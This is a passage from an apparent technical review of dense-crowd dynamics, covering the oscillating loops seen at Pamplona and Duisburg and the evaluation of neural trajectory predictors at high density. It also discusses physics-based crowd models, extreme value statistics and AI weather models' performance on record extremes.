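Helbing's group called the last phase at Mina "crowd turbulence". Besides the irregular paths, they pointed to changes in velocity over a tenth of a second, which had the sharply peaked distribution typical of turbulent fluids. But they saw no large eddies and called the similarity limited. They thought earthquakes were a closer comparison, because the packed crowd sticks, stress builds up, and then the mass breaks into clusters that slip.

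Gu's group writes that "Crowd quakes are not turbulent but periodic", where "crowd quakes" is another common name for these events. Turbulent water moves unpredictably and mixes over time, but in Pamplona people came back close to where they had started, as Physics Today's *Dense crowds follow their own rules* (2025) explains.

The referees pointed out that one festival square could not settle this for crowds in general. One wrote that others had already reported similar motion, and that the loops were new but "a detail". Another wondered whether excited young people were moving the crowd on purpose. Gu's group replied with an analysis of surveillance video from the Love Parade in Duisburg, recorded before people died there, and found the same kind of loops. They also reported that once the Pamplona crowd was dense, nobody seemed to be pushing on purpose and people were trying to protect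 themselves.

The Duisburg evidence is thin. It consists of two clips, 102 and 25 seconds long, and the researchers could not correct either for the camera angle. They estimated the density, 8 ± 1 people per square metre, from a single frame of the shorter clip because the longer one was too blurred to count people. If the width rule holds, each loop should take about 8.5 seconds, so the longer clip contains about twelve loops and the shorter one about three. The 11-metre width that Gu and colleagues used for Duisburg is the extent of the region where they saw the loops, not a distance between walls, so the match with the width rule is less impressive than it looks.

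Still, a 2013 study by other researchers had already found a regular rhythm in the Duisburg crowd, though it described the motion as swaying back and forth. The crowd probably did move periodically, at least for a minute or two.

Helbing's group may still be right about Mina, because Gu and colleagues analysed Pamplona and Duisburg, where people were barely advancing, while the pilgrims at Mina were moving towards a bridge. In their replies to the referees, Gu and colleagues argue that speed oscillations in a moving crowd and changes of direction in a standing one need different explanations. The Mina video could settle the question. Nine minutes passed between the start of irregular motion and the accident, long enough for 30 loops of 18 seconds, so the method used to detect the rhythm in Pamplona should also detect it at Mina if it exists.

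| | Mina, 2006 | Pamplona, 2019 to 2024 | Duisburg, 2010 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What people were doing | Walking towards a bridge | Standing and waiting | Trying to get in or out of a festival |
| Density (people per square metre) | Local values above 10 | Average near 6, local values up to 9 | 8 ± 1, from one frame |
| Motion | Stop-and-go waves, then irregular | Loops | Loops |
| Where it set in | Waves at a highest local density of about 7 | Average density of 4.0 ± 0.5 | Not measured |
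| Outcome | Fatal crush | No serious injuries reported | 21 deaths |

The referees found the data more convincing than the theory. In the second round of review, one still found it counterintuitive that active friction should drive a crowd that is almost standing still. This referee suggested that new arrivals might set off chains of small movements as people fill gaps, or that people might be trying to stay close to friends. Another had asked whether people entering from the side streets could produce the rotation. Gu's group answered that this inflow would have to pulse every 18 seconds to explain the rhythm, and that the crowd's speed would then pulse too, which it does not. Two of the three referees recommended publication in *Nature*. The third thought the theory needed stronger support and objected to the word "prediction" in the title. The published title no longer includes that word.

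### In what sense this is a phase transition

Both research groups describe sudden transitions, and Gu and colleagues use the physicists' term "phase transition". Such a change is perfectly sharp only in an infinitely large system. A kettle of boiling water contains so many molecules that the difference is negligible. But if 500 people move together in a crowd of 5,000, the crowd has room for only about ten groups of that size, so the threshold will be at least somewhat blurred. The uncertainty of 0.5 people per square metre may partly reflect this blurring.

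The term is still partly apt, because the crowd has no preferred rhythm below the threshold and a clear one above it. The rhythm appeared at a similar density in each of the three years for which the researchers could measure density. The loops start small and grow. Kammeraat and Henkes therefore class the change in their theory as second-order, meaning that the new kind of motion grows from nothing instead of appearing at full strength. The rhythm appears abruptly even so, because even a tiny loop takes a definite time to complete.

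The measurements do not support a single critical density for all crowds. One referee pointed to an experiment with up to 600 people in a 10 by 10 metre enclosure, or up to 6 per square metre, in which the crowd did not oscillate. Cordes and colleagues used the same experiment for the waiting crowd described in the last section. The enclosure's width cannot explain the difference, because the two halves of the Pamplona crowd were about as narrow and did oscillate. Gu's group answered that "density is not the sole state variable" and that dense crowds do not have to oscillate. Even in Pamplona, the loops stop when the mayor appears on the balcony and everybody pays attention.

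The number of people may matter as well. Gu's group accepts that loops may never form below some minimum crowd size, but it cannot determine that size from its data or theory. In Kammeraat and Henkes's theory, the threshold depends on the size of the system. Physicists know how the boiling point of water depends on pressure, but nobody has a comparable rule for crowds. In Pamplona, density also rises before noon along with other things, such as excitement and the amount people have drunk, so researchers cannot separate their effects using the video.

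The thresholds at Mina and Pamplona are closer than they seem. The waves at Mina began when the highest local density reached about 7 people per square metre. If the highest local density is twice the average, this corresponds to an average of about 3.5, close to the 4 at Pamplona. The Mina figure would also have been lower if the researchers had computed local density over a larger radius. But the similarity could be a coincidence, because the crowd at Mina changed from walking to stop-and-go waves, while the crowd at Pamplona changed from standing to moving in loops.

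### Why the transition is not the same as a crush

Pamplona's opening ceremony has taken place for more than a century, and according to Physics Today, nobody has ever reported a serious injury there. Gu and colleagues found the transition in every year they filmed. When the crowd enters the dense regime, hundreds of people lose control of where they are going. Half an hour later, the orchestras march out and the crowd leaves.

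Helbing and colleagues also studied video from the same place in Mina during the 2005 pilgrimage and found qualitatively similar motion. Crowd pressure, a warning measure that combines density with how much velocities vary, peaked lower that year, and there was no accident.

So something else has to happen before people die. Gu and Guiselin suggest that Pamplona stays safe because the event lasts only an hour or two and people come willingly, with some idea of the risk. Physics Today points to the side streets, which can relieve the pressure when the crowd pushes against the edge of the square. At Duisburg, people were in a narrow entrance with few ways out. These guesses are plausible, but the two crowds differed in too many ways to tell which difference mattered.

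Falls are probably the most important missing step. Sieben and Seyfried traced the Duisburg deaths to people falling in waves that ran through the crowd, and the disaster at Mina also spread from people on the ground. People may have time to keep their feet when everyone nearby moves the same way in a loop a metre across, but they don't when a wave suddenly changes direction. The equations for the Pamplona crowd don't include falls, and Chatagnon and colleagues say their own model still needs them.

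The loops are still dangerous, because a group weighing tens of tonnes can crush people against a wall and nobody inside it can stop. Gu and colleagues therefore propose watching for the rhythm as an early warning. In Pamplona, such a warning would correctly detect the motion every 6 July, but so far no disaster has followed.

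## Neural networks trained on pedestrian data

Unlike the knowledge-based models, a learned predictor does not assume that people choose how to move. It could also learn how people move when the crowd carries them along, if someone had recorded enough such crowds. What it can forecast therefore depends heavily on which crowds are in its training data.

### How Social LSTM works

Much later work builds on Social LSTM, which Alexandre Alahi and colleagues published in 2016. An LSTM (long short-term memory) is a neural network that reads a sequence one item at a time. With each item, it updates a list of numbers, called the hidden state, that summarizes the sequence so far.

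Other software first finds the people in each video image and converts their locations into positions on the ground, typically every 0.4 seconds. The network uses the resulting tracks. Korbmacher, Dang and Tordeux (2023), in *Predicting pedestrian trajectories at different densities*, gave the network 3.6 seconds of tracks (nine positions per person at that rate) and had it predict the next 4.8 seconds (twelve positions).

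*Social LSTM with Dynamic Occupancy Modeling for Realistic Pedestrian Trajectory Prediction* (Alia, Chraibi and Seyfried, 2025) describes the steps in between. Each person gets a separate LSTM, which processes that person's positions in order. Its hidden state comes to reflect how the person has been moving, such as whether they are turning or slowing down, although nobody decides in advance what each number in it stands for.

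The network then has to account for other people. One person may have two neighbours and another twenty, but the network needs an input of fixed size. Social LSTM lays a grid over the ground around each person and adds up the hidden states of the neighbours in each square, a step called pooling. The pooled numbers encode roughly where the neighbours are and how they are moving. People outside the grid have no effect. The LSTM combines the pooled numbers with the person's own hidden state to predict the next position, then treats that prediction as the newest observation and repeats the cycle until it has all twelve positions.

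The network starts training with random internal weights, so its first predictions are random too. The training program measures the distance between each predicted position and the person's actual position, squares it, and averages the result over people and time steps. It then adjusts the weights slightly to make this average smaller. Korbmacher and colleagues went through their training data 12 times. The standard version of this training has no penalty for predicting two people in the same place.

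Squaring the error can make training favour a path that nobody takes. Suppose half the people who approach a pillar pass one metre to the left of its centre and half pass one metre to the right. A network that always predicts "left" is correct half the time and two metres off otherwise, so its average squared error is 2. A network that predicts a path straight through the pillar is always one metre off, so its average squared error is 1, and training favours it.

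### What newer networks add

*Recent Advances in Multi-Agent Human Trajectory Prediction* (Finet, Da Silva Martins and colleagues, 2025) reviews 203 papers published since 2020. Many newer networks replace the grid with attention, which gives each neighbour a weight, so somebody approaching quickly can count for more than somebody closer who is walking away. Others link people in a graph, and some of these treat a group of friends as a unit. Most networks now predict several possible paths, commonly 20, which deals with the pillar problem because some paths can go left and others right.

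*VISTA* (Da Silva Martins, Aldea and Le Hégarat-Mascle, 2025) combines several of these ideas. Its network uses an image of the scene and a person's past track to map where the person is likely to be at the end of the forecast. It picks a destination from this map and builds the path towards it step by step, using attention each time to account for everyone else in the scene. When the researchers removed the destination in a test on campus footage, the error of the best predicted path more than tripled.

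It is less clear how much these networks learn about interaction. In their review, Finet and colleagues cite a 2021 analysis that found leading networks "mostly walk alone", meaning that they continued a person's past movement well but made less use of what others were doing. They also note that leading networks often differ by only a few centimetres, and that simple linear forecasts can do surprisingly well on the standard data.

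### How dense the training crowds are

The standard data are two collections of outdoor recordings called ETH and UCY, which together contain 54.5 minutes of video and 2,206 people. Finet and colleagues found that researchers cite them more than any other pedestrian data. For denser crowds, Korbmacher and colleagues used experiments by Forschungszentrum Jülich, a German research centre, in which volunteers walked in both directions through a corridor four metres wide. Alia and colleagues used recordings of visitors to the 2022 Festival of Lights in Lyon, France, as did the VISTA team. In *STDDN*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2026) used ETH, UCY and a recording from Grand Central Terminal in New York to train a crowd simulator that combines a neural network with an equation from fluid dynamics.

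| Recordings | Average density (people per square metre) | Highest density reported |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ETH, two outdoor scenes | 0.13 to 0.14 | 0.35 |
| UCY, three outdoor scenes | 0.21 to 0.38 | 0.52 |
| Jülich corridor, six experiments | 0.38 to 3.0 | 3.8 |
| Lyon festival, part of one square | 0.95 | 2.2 |
| Lyon festival, nine scenes | Not given | 4 |
| Six scenes for the 2026 simulator | 0.01 to 0.24 | Not given |

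The two Lyon figures probably differ because Alia and colleagues used a single area of 9 by 6.5 metres, while the VISTA team used all nine scenes. The VISTA paper does not specify whether its figure of 4 is an average over an area or a local value.

Alia and colleagues sorted their tracks into four density bands and called the top one "very high density". But its data reach only 2.2 people per square metre, just below the density at which Seyfried and colleagues estimate that contact becomes hard to avoid. The Jülich corridor was denser, but still just below the density at which the Pamplona crowd began to move in loops, and far below the densities at Mina.

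Liu and colleagues present crowd simulation as a tool for public safety and evacuation planning, but their data are the sparsest in the table. They chose the Grand Central segment because it was dense, yet it averages 0.094 people per square metre, or nearly 11 square metres per person. In their sparsest scene, each person has more than 80 square metres. Some of this sparseness comes from how they measured density. They put one ETH scene at 0.016 people per square metre, while Korbmacher and colleagues put it at 0.14. Liu and colleagues treat the scene as 80 by 20 metres, which probably includes a lot of empty ground.

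Data on dense crowds is scarce partly because people block each other from the camera's view and tracking software mistakes one person for another. Privacy law also limits what researchers can publish. Finet and colleagues conclude that data sets representative of high-density crowds are still missing.

### Accurate positions, colliding bodies

Korbmacher and colleagues compared two networks with two knowledge-based models across this range of densities. The networks were Social LSTM and a plain LSTM that receives only a person's own past track. The knowledge-based models were the social force model and ORCA, both fitted to the same data. The simplest model in the comparison predicted that each person would keep walking at their current speed and in their current direction. The researchers held back 15 per cent of the data for the final test, so the test tracks were new to the networks but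 came from the same kinds of crowd as the training data.

Both networks had a lower average displacement error than the knowledge-based models at every density in the corridor and in nearly all the outdoor scenes. ORCA did especially badly above 2 people per square metre, where it finds hardly any velocities that avoid everyone, so its simulated people tend to freeze.

The ranking changed when the researchers counted collisions. They drew a circle around each predicted position and recorded the share of predictions in which circles overlapped. The networks produced many more collisions than the knowledge-based models and the real tracks. ORCA produced none, although its predicted positions were far off. The social force model came closest to the real collision rate. The networks were the better choice for predicting where one person would be in five seconds, but researchers who wanted a physically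 possible crowd had good reason to keep using the social force model.

The collision count depends on the size of the circles. The real people in the corridor were hardly ever counted as colliding with a radius of 10 centimetres, but often were with 20, because people in a dense crowd can stand closer together than two circles of that size allow. Outdoors, the method also counted friends walking side by side as collisions. Korbmacher and colleagues therefore added a second measure, the time until two people would collide if both kept their current velocity. This measure was less sensitive to the radius, and the knowledge-based models still did better.

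The most surprising result was that the plain LSTM, which received no information about other pedestrians, had smaller position errors and fewer collisions than Social LSTM in dense corridors. In the sparse outdoor scenes, Social LSTM was slightly more accurate. One possible reason is that people in a packed stream can do little except keep walking, so their own last few steps are enough to predict most of their next movements. The constant-velocity forecast also became more accurate as density rose. At high density, pooling may have added more noise than information, since the grid combined the movements of many neighbours.

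The results from Lyon suggest that this is not a general rule. When Alia and colleagues trained separate networks for each density band, Social LSTM produced fewer collisions than the plain LSTM in every band, with a rate of 51 per cent against 62 per cent in the densest. The plain LSTM's position error was about two centimetres lower in the densest band, and Social LSTM's was about one centimetre lower in the next. The densest band had only 310 test tracks, so such small differences mean little. The 2023 result may have depended on the opposing streams in the corridor or on details of the training.

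### Why the usual score misleads

Average displacement error is a distance in metres, so a program that predicts no movement in a dangerous, slow-moving jam can score better than one that predicts free walking fairly accurately. If a jam creeps forward at 0.05 metres per second, a program that predicts nobody will move is off by 0.24 metres after 4.8 seconds. If someone walks freely at 1.3 metres per second, and a program gets the direction right but the speed wrong by 10 per cent, it is off by 0.62 metres after the same time. Averaged over all twelve predicted positions, the errors are 0.13 metres in the jam and 0.34 metres for the free walker.

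The measure that Johansson and colleagues used for calibration avoids this because it expresses error relative to the distance covered. By that measure, the error is 100 per cent for the jam forecast and 10 per cent for the free walker forecast.

An average error can also hide the event that matters most. Suppose a wave throws ten of 1,000 people in the jam three metres while the others creep forward as before. The forecast that nobody moves misses the wave completely, but its mean error after 4.8 seconds rises only from 0.24 to 0.27 metres. *Safety-oriented pedestrian trajectory prediction at urban intersections using time-to-collision and crossing-zone context* (2026) makes the same criticism of road-traffic forecasts, whose average scores may obscure rare but large failures.

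As a real example, the table shows how Social LSTM performed on the Lyon data when Alia and colleagues trained it on all densities together and minimised only the position error.

| Density band | Average displacement error (metres) | Predicted tracks with a collision (per cent) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Low | 0.40 | 42 |
| Medium | 0.28 | 29 |
| High | 0.22 | 37 |
| Very high | 0.21 | 57 |

The position error falls by almost half from the top row to the bottom, but the collision rate nearly doubles between the medium and the very high density bands. Part of this increase may come from the measure, because the researchers used circles with a radius of 20 centimetres at every density. Even so, a reader could not detect any worsening from the position error alone.

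When a model produces several futures, researchers often score only the one closest to the truth. On the Lyon data, VISTA's 20 futures were 0.64 metres off on average, while the best of them was 0.18 metres off. An operator cannot know in advance which of the 20 will be the best. Finet and colleagues recommend reporting results for several different numbers of futures and separately for each density band, so that a good score in sparse scenes cannot hide failures in crowded ones.

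### Training networks to avoid collisions

Korbmacher and colleagues tried the obvious remedy of training Social LSTM with an added penalty for predictions in which people were about to collide. In sparse scenes, the penalty halved the number of collisions without increasing the position error. In the corridor, it cut collisions by 20 per cent and slightly reduced the position error.

In the denser Lyon crowds, the same kind of penalty reduced collisions but made the positions less accurate. Alia and colleagues blamed the fixed 20-centimetre radius of the circles representing people, which pushes predicted people further apart than real people stand. For their own penalty, they measured how close together people were in each scene and shrank the circles to match, in one example to a radius of about 16 centimetres. This reduced the collision rate in the densest band from 57 to 46 per cent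 and the position error by about a centimetre. They still used the 20-centimetre radius to score the result. We cannot tell how many of the remaining collisions are mistakes without the collision rate of the real tracks on the same measure.

VISTA's collision rate on the Lyon data was 0.03 per cent, clearly better than the 2.14 per cent of a strong competitor. The test was also harder in one respect, because the researchers trained on eight scenes and tested on the ninth. But the 0.03 per cent cannot be compared with the 46 per cent from Alia and colleagues, who counted the share of people who collide at least once. The VISTA team counted the share of all pairs of people, at all time steps, who are too close. A scene with 60 people has 1,770 pairs, which makes 21,240 chances to collide over twelve time steps, so a rate of 0.03 per cent is about six collisions. If nobody is in more than one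 of these, twelve of the 60 people collide, which is 20 per cent on the measure Alia and colleagues used.

Simulating people walking towards each other remained difficult. Liang and Lee (2026), in *Simulation of collision avoidance behavior in crowd movement by data-driven approach*, cite collision rates for earlier networks of above 30 per cent in one-way streams and above 50 per cent in two-way streams. They found that a penalty based on time to collision did not stop head-on collisions, so they examined 30 encounters in the Jülich corridor. People there typically accelerated sideways early on, then held or reduced this sideways movement once it was enough to get past. When Liang and Lee based a penalty on this behaviour, simulated collisions between people walking in opposite directions fell to about the rate in the real experiment.

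Their simulated crowd also formed lanes. In their earlier review, Korbmacher and Tordeux thought networks were good at predicting the movement of a few people over a few seconds but had not yet been shown to reproduce the collective patterns of a large crowd. Networks can now reproduce at least one well-known pattern, although it occurs in crowds where people still have room to step aside.

All these penalties train the network to predict that people avoid contact, as knowledge-based models also assume. This improves forecasts for festival visitors and commuters, but pushes in a crush spread through contact, so a penalty that removes contact also removes that spread. The tracks don't record forces either, so a person under great pressure and a person standing comfortably can look the same in the data if neither is moving.

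The forecasts are also short. Five seconds can be enough for a car to brake or a robot to swerve, but not for staff to close a gate and redirect the people behind it. The VISTA team also tested 30-second forecasts using drone footage of a university campus.

### Vision-language models

A vision-language model answers questions about images or video in ordinary language. Control-room staff could show it a camera feed and ask whether the crowd is in danger, without first extracting tracks or training a network on pedestrian data. There seems to be no published test of how well these models judge the danger of a crush.

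*RiskCueBench* (2026) comes closest to testing whether a model can recognise a developing crush. It contains 1,648 videos of protests, car crashes, arson and cruise ship collisions. A model has to infer from early signs that something is about to go wrong, which makes the test more relevant than the many video tests about events already on screen. But a protest can become dangerous for reasons unrelated to density, such as a fire or a fight, so a high score would be weak evidence that a model can recognise a crush.

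*Are Multimodal LLMs Ready for Surveillance?* (2026) tests whether multimodal LLMs can detect unusual events in surveillance video without special training. But a developing crush may not look unusual. Even some visitors inside the Duisburg crowd thought it was normal festival crowding.

Other researchers use these models for the simpler task of counting, as in *CrowdCue* (2026). Good average performance can hide failures in counting too. *HAJJv2-CrowdCount* (2026) compared three recent counting models on video of pilgrims, which they had not been trained on. The model with the lowest average error was not the most accurate in dense scenes, and according to the paper, none of the three is ready for use at extreme density.

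Language models can also assist a learned predictor, for example by describing the scene or suggesting where people might be going. Finet and colleagues thought in 2025 that language models needed too much computing power for real-time use and were weak at geometry, so they saw the models as an addition to existing networks. Newer models may well do better, but only tests on dense crowds would show whether they do.

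Such a test would be difficult to design. The square in Pamplona is packed but no disaster has followed, so it is not obvious whether the correct answer for a picture of it is "dangerous" or "safe". Videos of famous disasters are a poor alternative, because a model may have seen them in training and could recognise Duisburg, for example, without detecting the danger. Even developers of specialised crowd software have few dangerous scenes to work with. *Validated Adaptation for Aerial Crowd Monitoring at Mass Gathering Scale* (2026) tested a congestion alert on only two, and the alert missed one.

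## Two ways of predicting beyond the data: added physics and statistical extrapolation

Curve A is Weidmann's curve relating walking speed to crowd density. Curve B is a hypothetical variant in which speed never falls below 0.05 metres per second, so even a packed crowd keeps creeping forward. The two curves are identical up to an average density of about 4.9 people per square metre.

| Average density (people per square metre) | Flow on curve A (people per metre of width per second) | Flow on curve B |
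| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 1.21 | 1.21 |
| 4 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| 5 | 0.19 | 0.25 |
| 7 | 0 | 0.35 |
| 9 | 0 | 0.45 |

At 9 people per square metre, curve A predicts that nobody gets through a five-metre exit, while curve B predicts that 135 people a minute do. Recordings of ordinary crowds cannot show which is right, because even at 5 people per square metre the predicted speeds differ by only 1.3 centimetres per second, far less than published fundamental diagrams differ from one another.

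A good fit to ordinary crowds is therefore not enough to predict a crush. A forecaster must either work out what happens when bodies touch and add that to the model, or assume that a pattern in the data continues and extend it statistically.

### What modellers added after Mina

Yu and Johansson (2007), in *Modeling Crowd Turbulence by Many-Particle Simulations*, changed the social force model so that repulsion rises much more steeply at close range. For a neighbour directly ahead, the force is

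f = F exp[−d/D₀ + (D₁/d)²]

where d is the distance between the centres of the two people, F is 160 newtons, D₀ is 0.31 metres and D₁ is 0.45 metres. The term with D₁ is the new one. At a distance of one metre, it raises the force only from 6.4 to 7.8 newtons, which would be hard to notice in a recording of shoppers. At 30 centimetres, it raises the force from 61 to 577 newtons.

In a packed crowd, a shift of a few centimetres now changes the force enough to throw people aside, and they disturb their neighbours. Yu and Johansson simulated two streams merging in a 40-by-20-metre area similar to the site at Mina. As they added people, smooth walking gave way to stop-and-go waves and then to irregular motion, but the flow never fell to zero.

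Moussaïd, Helbing and Theraulaz (2011), in *How simple rules determine pedestrian behavior and crowd disasters*, replaced the repulsion between walkers with two rules. Each simulated person picks the direction that gives the most direct route to their destination around any obstacles. They then walk slowly enough to stay at least half a second from a collision, so if the nearest obstacle is 40 centimetres ahead, they walk at no more than 0.8 metres per second. Bodies push each other apart only when they touch.

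The rules matched laboratory recordings of people dodging each other in a corridor, and they also produced lanes and stop-and-go waves. In very dense simulated crowds, the contact forces dominated and pushed people around. The sizes of these displacements followed a power law with an exponent of 1.95 ± 0.09, close to the 2.01 measured at Mina. The corridor recordings could not have helped to set the contact forces, which are zero in normal walking, so making the simulated bodies twice as stiff would not change how well the model fits those recordings.

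Golas, Narain and Lin (2014), in *Continuum Modeling of Crowd Turbulence*, treated the crowd partly as a continuous material, similar to sand. Where the local density exceeds 3.5 people per square metre, the model adds two forces. One pushes people towards emptier space. The other is friction, which holds neighbours together until the strain is too great and they slip. The simulated crowd therefore breaks into clusters that stick and then suddenly move. When the researchers removed friction from their simulation of Mina, the irregular motion disappeared.

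The model by Golas and colleagues also uses a speed curve like curve B. An earlier version of the curve fell to zero at high density, but they set a minimum speed of 0.01 metres per second. This is a fifth of curve B's minimum, so at 9 people per square metre the flow would be 0.09 people per metre per second instead of 0.45.

The legs-and-bodies model that Chatagnon and colleagues published in 2026 also models how people keep their balance. The simulated crowd can move in waves or loops, freeze into a regular pattern, or become disordered. The researchers varied how people balance but kept the average density at 4 people per square metre in all the reported simulations, so the model does not yet predict the density at which a real crowd would start to move in loops.

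These models explain the motion differently. Golas and colleagues consider friction essential. The 2007 and 2011 models produced irregular motion without it, but Golas and colleagues object that the 2007 model did not show clusters of people moving together and that the 2011 model did not match the crowd pressure measured at Mina. Yu and Johansson attribute the irregular motion to steep repulsion at close range, while Chatagnon and colleagues found that the exact form of the repulsion had little effect on their waves and loops. Different mechanisms can produce similar patterns, as they can with lanes in ordinary crowds.

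### Fitting after the event, and predicting before it

None of these models predicted a kind of crowd motion before researchers observed it. Yu and Johansson compared their results with the Mina data that had prompted their model. Moussaïd and colleagues compared their exponent with one published in 2007. Golas and colleagues simulated Mina and Duisburg after both disasters.

*Modeling crowd pressure and turbulence through a mixed-type continuum approach*, by Liang, Yang and colleagues (2023), goes furthest in assuming the result it is meant to predict. In their equations, people respond to the density ahead of them at low densities, respond half as fast in a middle range, and stop responding above a density that the modeller chooses. Small disturbances can grow above that density, so the modeller's choice determines where the transition occurs. The equations also assume that panic makes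 people walk faster and push harder, although few measurements were available to set its strength. That assumption is questionable for Duisburg, the disaster to which they applied the model, because several witnesses there rejected the idea of a mass panic.

Modellers who know the outcome can keep adjusting a model until it produces that outcome, and readers rarely see the versions that failed. Suppose a wrong model has a one-in-ten chance of matching a disaster by luck. If a team tries ten such models independently, the chance that at least one matches is 65 per cent. A team avoids this problem if it commits to a single model and makes its prediction before the event.

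The loops in Pamplona tested whether the older models could predict something new. The papers from 2007, 2011 and 2014 describe waves and irregular motion, but not loops with a steady rhythm. However, their simulations were mostly of people trying to get somewhere, whereas the people in Pamplona were standing and waiting. Chatagnon and colleagues' model does produce loops, but it appeared a year after the discovery. The rule that the time per loop depends on the width of the crowd comes closest to a successful prediction, because it fitted the faster loops after security staff split the crowd. But the rule and its test come from the same paper and festival.

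A better test would be easy to arrange. Before the next festival in Pamplona, each group of modellers could publish the density at which they expect the loops to begin and how long they expect each loop to take if staff divide the crowd in a different place.

In their 2025 review, Chatagnon and colleagues conclude that the classical models work adequately at low and intermediate densities. Some models can partly reproduce dense crowds once modellers add parameters and mechanisms, but "there is no universal model or consensus". They also warn that small changes to the constants in force-based models can lead to very different results.

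Defenders of added physics can reply that the relevant mechanisms are the same everywhere. People at Mina and Duisburg had similar bodies and lost their balance under the same gravity. If a model describes these mechanisms correctly, it should also work at a site where nobody has filmed a dense crowd. Golas and colleagues provide some support for this, because their simulations of the two disasters used the same constants and both produced irregular motion. However, the irregular motion began at a local density of about 7 people per square metre in the Mina simulation and 5.5 in the Duisburg one, and they had no detailed measurements from Duisburg to check the difference.

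The reply is sound in principle. Engineers can predict how a new bridge will carry its load because they have tested the steel separately. Crowd researchers have begun to do something similar. In one experiment described in the 2025 review, they pushed a queue of 20 volunteers and recorded how the push travelled from body to body. In other experiments, researchers pushed one person at a time and calculated how soon the person's centre of mass would move beyond their feet, which predicted with up to 80 per cent accuracy whether the person would step. But in most such experiments researchers push people from the front, back or side, while pushes in a crowd come from every direction and there may be no room to step.

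### Extending the tail by statistics

Extreme value theory estimates the frequency of very rare events without modelling their causes. Flood engineers use it to estimate the height of floods larger than any on record. Suppose a station's operators measure the highest local density on the platform every day for 1,000 days, and it exceeds 3 people per square metre on 100 of them. They want to know how often it will exceed 7, which has never happened.

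The method uses only the 100 busiest days and looks at how far each was above 3. A theorem from the 1970s shows that, for a wide range of distributions, the amounts by which values exceed a high enough threshold approximately follow one family of curves, called the generalised Pareto distribution:

P(excess > y) = (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ)

Here σ sets the typical size of an excess, and ξ sets how quickly large excesses become rare. If ξ is negative, there is a maximum that the density can never exceed. If ξ is zero, the formula becomes exp(−y/σ), and each further step up in density divides the probability by the same factor. If ξ is positive, the tail follows a power law and extreme values are much more common. With σ at 0.4, the station gets these answers:

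| ξ | How often the daily maximum exceeds 7 people per square metre |
| --- | --- |
| −0.1 | Never |
| 0 | Once in about 600 years |
| 0.1 | Once in 28 years |

One hundred busy days are too few to choose between these answers, because they determine ξ only to within about ±0.1. The uncertainty shrinks with the square root of the number of busy days, so reducing it to 0.01 would take 10,000 of them, or about 270 years of data from the station.

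The calculation also assumes that the same mechanism produces ordinary and extreme days. On an ordinary busy day, people limit the crowding by waiting at the top of the stairs or walking to an emptier part of the platform. If an exit is blocked and the people arriving cannot see the jam, this limit fails and the density rises for a different reason. The data from the 100 busy days contain no information about how fast or how far it will rise. Similarly, an engineer can learn very little about what happens if a dam breaks from fifty years of floods caused by rain.

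The theorem still holds in such a case, but the "high enough threshold" may have to lie above the density at which the new mechanism takes over, where the station has no data. Measurements at those densities could make the method useful there. At Mina, for example, the power law for displacements describes a crowd that was already stopping and starting, and nobody could have estimated its exponent from the smooth walking half an hour earlier.

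### An AI weather model that had never seen a strong storm

Weather offers a much better test of extrapolation. Researchers have more than 40 years of global data, can check forecasts every day, and can compare neural networks with models that solve the physical equations of the atmosphere. The networks also learn patterns from past data and apply them to new cases, though without the Pareto formula.

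The clearest experiment is in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* by Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025). A "gray swan" is an event that is physically possible but stronger than anything in the training data. The team trained a network called FourCastNet on weather from 1979 to 2015. Stronger storms have lower pressure at their centres, so for one version they removed every moment when air pressure anywhere in the tropics fell below 988 hectopascals, which roughly removes all storms of Categories 3 to 5. For a control version, they removed the same amount of data at random but kept the strong storms. They trained each version five times from different random starting weights.

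The researchers then tested the networks on 20 Category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023, in which the pressure fell below 970 hectopascals. The full version and the control underestimated the storms somewhat but forecast their development fairly well. The version trained without strong storms hardly ever forecast a pressure below 980 hectopascals. When it started from a storm stronger than any in its training data, it predicted that the storm would weaken.

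The ordinary test results did not reveal this, because the network trained without strong storms was about as accurate as the others on global weather, on weak storms and on the paths of strong ones. Its forecasts also contained no sign that they were unreliable. For Hurricane Lee, which became a Category 5 storm in 2023, it forecast a moderate Category 3.

Sun and colleagues also removed the strong storms from only one ocean region at a time. A network that had seen no strong storms in the Western Pacific still forecast that all 13 Category 5 storms there would intensify, and for three of them it did about as well as the network trained on all the data. It had apparently learned from strong storms in other oceans, which form in the same way.

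Storms outside the tropics can have equally low pressure, but training on many of them did not help the network whose training data left out strong tropical storms. Storms outside the tropics get their energy from temperature differences between air masses, while tropical storms get it from the heat that water vapour releases as it condenses. So the network could apply what it had learned in one place to storms in another, but only if they worked in the same way.

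### Do AI models fail on record-breaking weather?

*Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) made a broader comparison, which at first seemed to show that AI models fail on extremes in general. It collected local records for heat, cold and wind, defined as values more extreme than any measured at the same place in the same calendar month from 1979 to 2017. In 2020 alone, there were 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records, counting each grid cell and time separately.

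Zhang and colleagues compared three leading AI models with HRES, the high-resolution physics-based model of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. Most of the AI models were more accurate than HRES across all weather, but HRES was more accurate for record-breaking weather at almost every forecast length. The AI models predicted too few records, and their errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which a record was broken. The researchers compare this to a soft cap on the values the models can predict.

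Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat extremes*, argue that much of this comes from how the comparison was set up. The three AI models give a single forecast and are trained to minimise squared error, which favours the average of the possible outcomes, as in the pillar example. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance of a record 40 degrees and a 90 per cent chance of 35. The best forecast by that measure is 35.5 degrees, which will be far too cool whenever the temperature reaches 40, even if the network's probabilities are exactly right. HRES instead calculates one possible course of the weather, which can be as extreme as the real one.

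Wessel and colleagues therefore compared models that produce dozens of possible forecasts. They tested two AI models from Google DeepMind against the European Centre's physics-based ensemble, using land temperatures from 2022. For record heat three days ahead, the AI models' probabilities scored 21 and 24 per cent better than the ensemble's on a standard measure. Between 39 and 45 per cent of the heat records were hotter than every forecast in the physics-based ensemble, compared with 9 to 21 per cent for the AI models.

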